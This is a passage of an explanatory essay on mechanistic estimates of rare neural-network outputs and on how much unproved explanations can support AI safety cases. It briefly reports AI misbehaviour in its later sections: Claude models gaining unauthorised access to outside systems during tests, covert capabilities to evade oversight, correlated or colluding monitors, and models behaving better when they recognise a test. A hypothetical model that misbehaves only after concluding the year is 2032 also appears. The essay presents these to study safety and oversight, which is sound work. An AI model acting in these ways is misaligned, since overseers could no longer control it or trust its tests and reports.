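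A fairer sample would fix the list of problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and accepts either a proof or a disproof of each. The best of the five AI systems tested solved 3% of them. Somebody could have recorded a heuristic prediction for each problem and scored the predictions later. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October solved many of the problems, so it is now too late to do this for those.

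## Tests of heuristic estimates on neural networks

Researchers can test heuristic estimates more quickly on neural networks than in mathematics, where it often took decades to learn whether a heuristic argument was right. They can calculate an estimate from a network's weights, run the network on billions of inputs, and compare the two. The results so far are the most direct evidence on whether heuristic arguments work as well for trained networks as they have for primes and gases.

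### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate, which comes from a network's weights and structure, has to compete with a very good alternative. Anyone can run the network on random inputs and average the results, and the error shrinks predictably as the number of runs grows. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectured that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well. According to this matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimation method, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the weights themselves. Given the explanation, the method meets three conditions:

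1. It takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than sampling's.
3. It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument puts the average output of a network with 100-bit inputs at 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method must give an estimate of 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless the explanation supplies a structural reason to think the other inputs behave similarly.

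ARC claims only that the method matches sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. For example, suppose only 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. Even with an explanation of which 10 bits matter, the method still has to try the combinations. If it has time to try only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling.

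ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and if the conditions are independent, multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ for all three. Estimating that probability by sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

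To prevent an explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC fixes the explanation first and then picks the question at random from a set so large that a list of all the answers would not fit in the explanation. ARC also proposes a stronger version of the principle, in which an algorithm tracks the training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes.

Neither version requires the estimation method to check that the explanation is true. Training might try many networks and keep an unusual one, and an algorithm that tracked the process could report this even without a short proof. ARC accepts this, but a regulator would have to trust the program that wrote the explanation.

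### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues use a small circuit to show how the presumption of independence can fail inside a computation. One circuit that gives their numbers takes three random bits, x, y and z, and has six gates:

1. G is 1 when x and z differ, which has probability 1/2.
2. P is 1 when x or y is 1, and Q is 1 when y or z is 1. Each has probability 3/4.
3. A is 1 when G and P are both 1, and B is 1 when G and Q are both 1. Independence gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for each.
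4. The output is 1 when A and B differ. Independence gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

Trying all eight inputs shows that the output is 1 only for 100 and 001, so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%. The figures for A and B are correct, even though G and P both depend on x. The error occurs in the last step, because A and B both require G to be 1 and so tend to agree.

The obvious repair is to presume independence only after taking G into account. When G is 1, the output is 1 if P and Q differ, which would have probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 if P and Q were independent. Since G is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or about 19%. This is closer to the truth but now too low, because the calculation still allows P and Q to both be 0. That cannot happen when x and z differ, since one of x and z must then be 1.

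A method that tracks pairs of gates avoids the problem. A and B are both 1 in two of the eight cases, so the chance that exactly one of them is 1 is 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is correct.

But a circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples of gates, so a practical method has to leave out some correlations, and it may then estimate an impossible probability. For example, suppose that on every input exactly one of three gates outputs 1, and each does so on a third of inputs. Assuming the gates are independent gives an estimate of 1/27 for the probability that all three output 1. Correcting for the correlations between pairs, while ignoring any further relation among the three, changes the estimate to −2/27. The true probability is 0, so the correction doubles the error and makes the estimate negative.

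Christiano and colleagues had the same trouble with a general method that takes advice about which correlations to track. The method often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. An impossible value at least shows that something is wrong, as the negative entropy did for the spin glass, but the 47% estimate for the small circuit looks reasonable.

### Cumulant propagation

This method tracks quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures any three-way relation that the lower-order cumulants do not account for, and so on. For a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. Dropping the high-order cumulants therefore generalizes the presumption of independence.

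Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the method to simple networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, passes numbers through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a fixed function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random Gaussian inputs, without running the network. The method has five steps:

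1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the first layer's weighted sums from the weights. This step is exact, and the sums are still Gaussian.
3. Calculate what ReLU does to these cumulants. For instance, a Gaussian value with average 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of about 0.40σ after ReLU. The other cumulants come from a series, which the method cuts off.
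4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer.
5. Read off the average output.

The estimate is exact for a network with one hidden layer, but with more layers, the sums that reach the second ReLU are not exactly Gaussian. In a wide random network, each sum has many weakly related terms, so it is nearly Gaussian and its high-order cumulants are small. Tracking cumulants to a higher order improves the estimate. If n is the number of neurons in a layer and K is the highest order tracked, the average squared error shrinks like 1/n^K.

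This works only with a correction for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Cutting off the series in step 3 therefore leaves an error in those terms that does not shrink either. Wu and colleagues treat the terms separately and also track one extra total when K is odd. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method no longer matched sampling on wide networks.

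### Results for wide random networks

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get an average squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs only about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial in place of ReLU, and a squared error of at most about 1/n². It concerns the average over random networks and does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular one.

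They also tested networks with ReLU, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At a width of 256, the gains depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Accuracy compared with sampling, for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Accuracy here means average squared error. The theorem implies that the method would again be more accurate than sampling at eight layers if the network were wide enough. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep or narrow random networks. Tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse in narrow networks.

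The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC has not tried to make it run quickly on real hardware.

For rare events the advantage was larger. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's value exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times smaller than that threshold, or about two in a million, the mechanistic estimate was typically off by less than 30%. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold.

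By the four grades, this result is a success in extreme cases, where the Cramér model failed. But Wu and colleagues drew every weight independently, so they built in much of the independence that the method assumes. Their test is a little like testing the Cramér model on Cramér's own random set instead of on the primes.

The Alignment Research Center's other early successes also concern random objects. One is an estimate of the chance that a random point lies on the right side of each of many random planes, a geometric problem similar to calculating a perceptron's storage capacity. In 2026 the center and the company AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the estimates for MLPs, again with random weights.

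In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using gradient descent on the mechanistic estimate of its error instead of on sampled errors. The small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as training moved the weights away from their random starting values.

### Rare outputs of small language models

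Before the work on random networks, ARC tried a simpler use of independence on trained language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random strings of tokens (words or parts of words), such as English words or pieces of Python code, and asked how often it would output a particular token next.

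The tests used tokens that the models chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The true frequencies came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token.

The main method based on independence, quadratic logit decomposition, works in four steps:

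1. Run the model on random inputs and record the vector of activations just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each vector into a part along one direction that matters for the target token and a remainder, chosen so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Presume that the parts are also independent, and combine every first part with every remainder. About 65,000 vectors give 4.3 billion combinations.
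4. Calculate the share of combinations that would produce the target token. Sorting the parts makes it unnecessary to go through all the combinations.

The main competing methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how much the search favored them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it would be in ordinary random sampling, each hit on that input is given a weight of 1/1,000.

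Wu and Hilton measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold underestimate counts the same for a rare token as for a common one. Underestimates count more than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

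Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than ordinary sampling. A method that only fitted a Gaussian was barely better than guessing a constant. In a talk the following year, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained that the team had first tried Gaussian models but found that they described typical outputs better than extreme ones. Splitting the vectors in two turned out to be the useful part of that attempt.

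ARC remained interested in methods that do not need to find an example of the dangerous behaviour. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never write a document that convinces it, because it could notice a wrong president or some other inconsistency. An analysis of the network might find the parts that check each detail and show what would happen if every check passed.

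The experiments did not test that kind of analysis, because quadratic logit decomposition uses only the model's last layer. It also learns the distribution of each part from sampled runs, which breaks ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates. Other methods outperformed it in 2024, but that result is therefore weak evidence against ARC's larger plan. It is better evidence about whether uncorrelated parts of a trained model's activations are independent.

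### The 2026 retest

The 2024 ranking also depended on a curve that Wu and Hilton fitted to each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities of the other tokens. They did this because importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. A developer estimating an unknown risk would not have true probabilities to fit the curve to.

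*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. It used an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Importance sampling again often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did not, but it systematically overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

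Parulekar and Liu trace the bias to step 2 of the method, which makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The two are equivalent in a Gaussian distribution. But activations in language models take extreme values much more often than a Gaussian would, so some dependence can remain after the correlations are removed.

They also tested a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with typical activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the selection. For example, if a tenth of the vectors pass at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion.

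The new estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because its errors were mostly overestimates.

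The new method still treats the coordinates of the activation vectors as independent in the distribution it uses to alter the copies. Parulekar and Liu allowed for frequent extreme values in each coordinate, and in their tuning runs a Gaussian version typically had about five times the error. Some estimates for strings of hexadecimal characters were still far too low, which they attribute mainly to extreme values that the fitted distribution described poorly.

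A safety case can't count on overestimates, because the presumption of independence can err in either direction. It overestimated the output of the three-input circuit, but it would badly underestimate the risk from three dangerous conditions that tend to occur together. In these language models, as with the primes, the approximations were least reliable in extreme cases.

### Why training is harder

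The simplest problem ARC poses that involves training uses an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent adjusts only the final weights. *Competing with sampling* says that cumulant propagation probably won't work even here. In a random network the low-order cumulants matter most, but some choices of the final weights make high-order ones more important.

A method that tracks only pairs could miss relations among three or more variables. Suppose two bits are random and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so the method finds no correlations and estimates a 1/8 chance that all three are 1, although this can never happen. If a trained network relied on a relation like this among many neurons, the method would need a way to identify which neurons to examine together.

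ARC's proposed solution is to describe the network's function as a polynomial and supply its coefficients as part of the explanation. The average output then depends on an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for other cases. Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice.

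For networks in general, ARC hopes that each step of training can update a list of the high-order relations to track. It has considered treating the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the methods for random networks would apply again. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a model could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A good description of the weights would then reveal little about the scrambled result.

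Since ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, experiments have not answered Matolcsi's objections to the search for explanations.

Wu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Fischer and colleagues had some success with a simpler version. Fischer's group tracked averages and covariances and used the estimates to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. This shows that low-order cumulants can be informative in some trained networks, but it does not test estimates of behaviour too rare to appear in samples.

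Sampling methods are also improving. Parulekar and Liu discuss a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a language model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question. The method steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing. A mechanistic estimate will have to compete with methods like this one, not just naive sampling.

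### Proofs about small trained models

Proofs avoid the presumption of independence, and in 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs, which they called compact proofs, by working out how the models find the largest number.

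Compact proofs gave tighter bounds when they relied on a more faithful account of how the model worked. But the models' weights deviated slightly from the pattern that the account described. Nobody had explained these deviations, so a proof had to assume the worst case, in which they all push the answer in the wrong direction. These worst-case errors added up across the model and loosened the final bound. Gross and colleagues identified these "structureless" errors as a major obstacle to extending the approach.

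Presuming that errors are independent can make the estimate of their total much smaller than the bound a proof can give. Suppose that 10,000 errors each change a result by 0.001, either up or down. A proof that uses only their size must allow for a total error of 10. If the directions are independent and equally likely, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A model that gives the right answer by a margin of 1 would then look very safe according to the heuristic estimate, though the proof could not guarantee the answer. But if training has made the errors line up, the total could be close to 10, which only the proof's bound covers.

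## How much weight an unproved explanation can bear in a safety case

A developer who treats those 10,000 small errors as independent gets a reassuring figure that nobody can prove. Whether a regulator should accept it depends on what the developer uses the figure for in the safety case and how likely the reasoning behind it is to be wrong.

### The parts of the argument

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model almost never gives a certain dangerous answer. A safety case based on an explanation would have four parts:

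1. **Claim:** the model gives the answer in about one conversation in a billion.
2. **Explanation:** the network gives the answer only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds in one conversation in 1,000.
3. **Inference:** 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a billion.
4. **Assumptions:** nothing else leads to the answer, the three conditions are independent, and real conversations resemble the ones in which the developer measured the rates.

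Published guidance already allows for such a case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence, and its types of evidence include "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates a case's logical validity from its soundness. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. In the example, nobody would dispute the multiplication, so nearly all the doubt is about the assumptions.

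The developer would also have to keep the explanation up to date. In other industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Further training changes a network's weights, so an explanation of the old weights may not apply to the new ones.

### Explanations in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports give explanations a much smaller role than this. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its main argument that the model had no hidden dangerous goals combined three claims: Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals, tests found no sign of them, and the model could not have hidden them from the tests. Anthropic considered none of these claims sufficient on its own.

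Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks studying the model's inner workings. Anthropic thought they would probably have noticed a dangerous goal that was active in many situations, but did not expect them to notice one that appears only in situations they had not studied. It also wrote that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive conclusion from them alone. The internal evidence therefore added some support on common behaviour but little on the rare cases, where a developer most needs an explanation.

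In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models and described its sources of evidence as "often independent". In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) divided the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

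Reviewers have found weak arguments in such reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one from inside the company and one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning. METR was more critical in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of the February report. METR did not think that part adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence.

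### The formula for argument failure

To allow for argument failure, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used a standard formula from probability theory:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

In the example, the claimed risk is 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is then 10⁻³, because something in real conversations makes the three conditions occur together. The total is

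10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and 99.99% of it comes from the second term. If the developer refined the explanation until the claimed risk fell to 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance of a flaw could matter far more than a calculated risk that small.

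The total of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two very different possibilities. With 10 million conversations a day, there would be about one dangerous answer every 100 days if the argument is sound, and about 10,000 a day if it is flawed. The developer would probably notice the second case soon after release, but there would be no such warning if the harm were a single catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues took their main example from particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists estimated the yearly risk that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

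The safety case for the collider relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. This reasoning was flawed, because if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would still be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave a lower risk, below 10⁻¹² a year, so the original conclusion was apparently right.

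One objection to the formula is that an unknown flaw could make the true risk lower instead of higher. However, a risk of 10⁻⁹ can fall very little but can rise a great deal. Another objection is that Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake themselves. They reply that if their method raises a risk estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, someone who thinks the method has only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

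### How likely a flaw is

We can't derive a single flaw rate from the mathematical record, but a few figures suggest a range. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the flaw rate, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Axiom's check of the classification of finite simple groups found about one noteworthy problem per 15 articles. Roughly a tenth of the leading physicists' unpublished answers were wrong.

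A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as happened with the classification. In the formula, this is a reason to lower the estimate of the risk given that the argument is flawed, but not the estimate of the chance that it is flawed.

A developer who claims a very low flaw rate needs a long record of success. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 arguments of some kind fail, the developer needs about 3,000 comparable arguments that all turned out to be right. For one in a million, the number is about three million. Nobody has a list of heuristic arguments nearly that long, and any complete list would include failures such as the circle packings. A 1% chance of a flaw is a reasonable guess for a type of argument with a good record. Explanations of trained networks have hardly any record, so 1% is probably too low for them.

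### Rare events need more caution

The same mistake distorts an estimate of a rare event much more than an estimate of a common one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer when some internal quantity is more than 6 standard deviations above its average. If the quantity follows a bell curve, it does so about once in a billion conversations. If the real spread is 10% larger than the developer thought, the model gives a dangerous answer about once in 40 million conversations, or 25 times as often. The same error raises the chance of being more than one standard deviation above the average only from 15.9% to 18.2%.

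A developer could detect that error by measuring the spread. But the distribution might have the right spread and still produce extreme values more often than a bell curve does, and typical behaviour would then give little warning. Maier's theorem exposed this kind of weakness in the Cramér model, and the estimates for small language models had the same kind of weakness.

It is therefore reasonable to trust a calculated average much more than a calculated one-in-a-billion risk, even if both come from the same explanation.

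### Programs that failed together

Safety engineers have tested the presumption of independence on software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority answer. The system's calculated reliability depends on assuming that the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a carefully tested program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more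 than 99.9% of cases.

But they failed together much too often. The expected numbers below follow from the versions' individual failure rates.

| Versions failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | About 130 | 1,255 |
| At least 3 | About 0.5 | 704 |
| At least 4 | About 0.001 | 361 |

The presumption of independence was wrong by a factor of 10 for two or more failures and by a factor of more than 100,000 for four or more. In two cases, eight versions failed at the same time.

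About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer considered an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other, so a common teacher cannot explain them all.

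The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had described it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that small changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of the shared failures.

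The question is relevant again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Programs written by copies of one model may share even more errors than those written by students at two universities did.

### Layers of safeguards

Developers often rely on several safeguards in case one fails. Suppose that training, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and limits on the model's access each fail to stop a harmful act one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a million. But if some common cause defeats all three one time in 1,000, all three fail about a thousand times as often.

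Strong covert capabilities could make both the tests and the monitor fail, because a model that can hide its intentions might get past both. Anthropic also uses Claude models to monitor and grade other Claude models. In its February report, Anthropic looked for signs of collusion between them and found none. But they could still fail together without colluding if the monitor overlooks the same things as the model it watches.

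Real incidents have had a common cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The same partner had built all four tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but missed one of the four because the search left out some tests with internet access.

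Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Under the formula, reduced trust in its own argument can alone give a developer good reason to raise its estimate of the total risk.

### What a reviewer could ask for

A reviewer can ask the developer to write down the explanation's predictions before anyone tests them. In the example, each pair of conditions should occur together in one conversation in a million, or about 10 times in ten million test conversations. If a pair occurs 200 times, the conditions are not independent and the claimed risk is wrong. This test needs far fewer conversations than waiting for all three conditions to occur at once, but passing it would not rule out a link that appears only among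 all three.

The reviewer can also ask for a second derivation based on different assumptions. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷. If the second argument shares the first one's flaw half the time, the total risk falls only to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Two derivations can agree and both be wrong, as the matching sign errors in the muon calculations showed, so the reviewer should compare their assumptions.

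Someone should also search for hidden structure. Ord and colleagues recommend using two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to try to show that the danger is real. For a network, the second team could look for inputs that trigger two of the conditions at once, or for something in the training data that links them. The developer should report everything the second team finds.

Researchers can measure how good such a search is by planting problems for it to find. Anthropic did this with its automated behavioural audits, which identified 7 of 10 quirks deliberately given to models. If a search for hidden structure found 70% of planted flaws and then found nothing in the real explanation, the chance of a flaw would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true.

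Finally, the safety case should state a limit on how much confidence its argument can justify. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10⁻³ if it were, the developer should not claim a total risk below 10⁻⁵, however small the calculated risk is. Claiming a lower total would require evidence that a flaw is less likely or that the risk given a flaw is smaller.

These checks require access to the model as well as to the written argument. In one review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) received an unredacted report and other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of its August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could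 also have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a report can judge its reasoning but cannot test an explanation against the network.

### What proofs and tests can add

A safety case based on a proof can fail too, which weakens the argument that the formula is a reason to reject unproved explanations altogether. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a general theory, a model of the particular situation, and calculations. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 99.9%, the model is adequate with probability 99%, and the calculations are correct with probability 99%. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 2.1%. If a computer-checked proof removed every calculation error, the chance would still be about 1.1%.

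Guaranteed safe AI still depends on a correct specification, and even small specifications are hard to write. Knight and Leveson rewrote theirs after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, although no version of the program was much longer than 1,000 lines. But a proof about the network would remove the presumption of independence, the weakest assumption in the example.

Defenders of explanations can add that testing alone cannot rule out very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in a billion, a developer would need about three billion test conversations without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. That is a reason to want an explanation.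 But Butler and Finelli also concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, which is a reason to distrust an explanation that multiplies small probabilities.

An explanation can be more useful when combined with tests. Suppose a million test conversations contain no dangerous answer. The true rate is then probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶, even if the explanation is wrong. With a 1% chance of a flaw in the explanation, the formula now gives a total of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 100 times lower than the limit from the tests alone and more than 300 times lower than the earlier total of 10⁻⁵.

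The calculation works only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests may find no failures, and an explanation checked against those tests may look right when it is wrong. Both kinds of evidence would then fail together, as the 27 programs often did.
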